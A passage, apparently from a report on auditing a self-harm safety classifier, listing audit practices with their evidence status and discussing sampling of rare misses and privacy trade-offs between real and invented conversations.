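| Audit random cases blind | Tested as a sampling method; the choice of auditors remains a judgment |
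| Investigate when one supplier dominates a category | Inference |
| Combine overlapping labels with Dawid-Skene | Tested in simulations and other fields; unsafe if suppliers share errors |
| Review suppliers yearly and after policy changes | Regular reviews exist on platforms; this schedule is an inference |

The audit needs care because serious risk is rare. Suppose the classifier should have flagged one in every 1,000 conversations that it left unflagged. A random sample of 384 unflagged conversations would have a 68 percent chance of containing none of these misses. The auditor could check more of the conversations that the classifier almost flagged, then correct for this when estimating the overall rate of misses. It should still include some conversations that the classifier rated completely safe, because they could contain a phrase that no supplier recognised.

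Real conversations about self-harm are also private. The developer could ask users for permission to include theirs in an audit, but the people who agree may differ from those who refuse. Invented conversations avoid the privacy problem but may omit expressions that the classifier needs to learn. An auditor could use both and report the results separately, so that good performance on invented cases does not hide failures on real ones.
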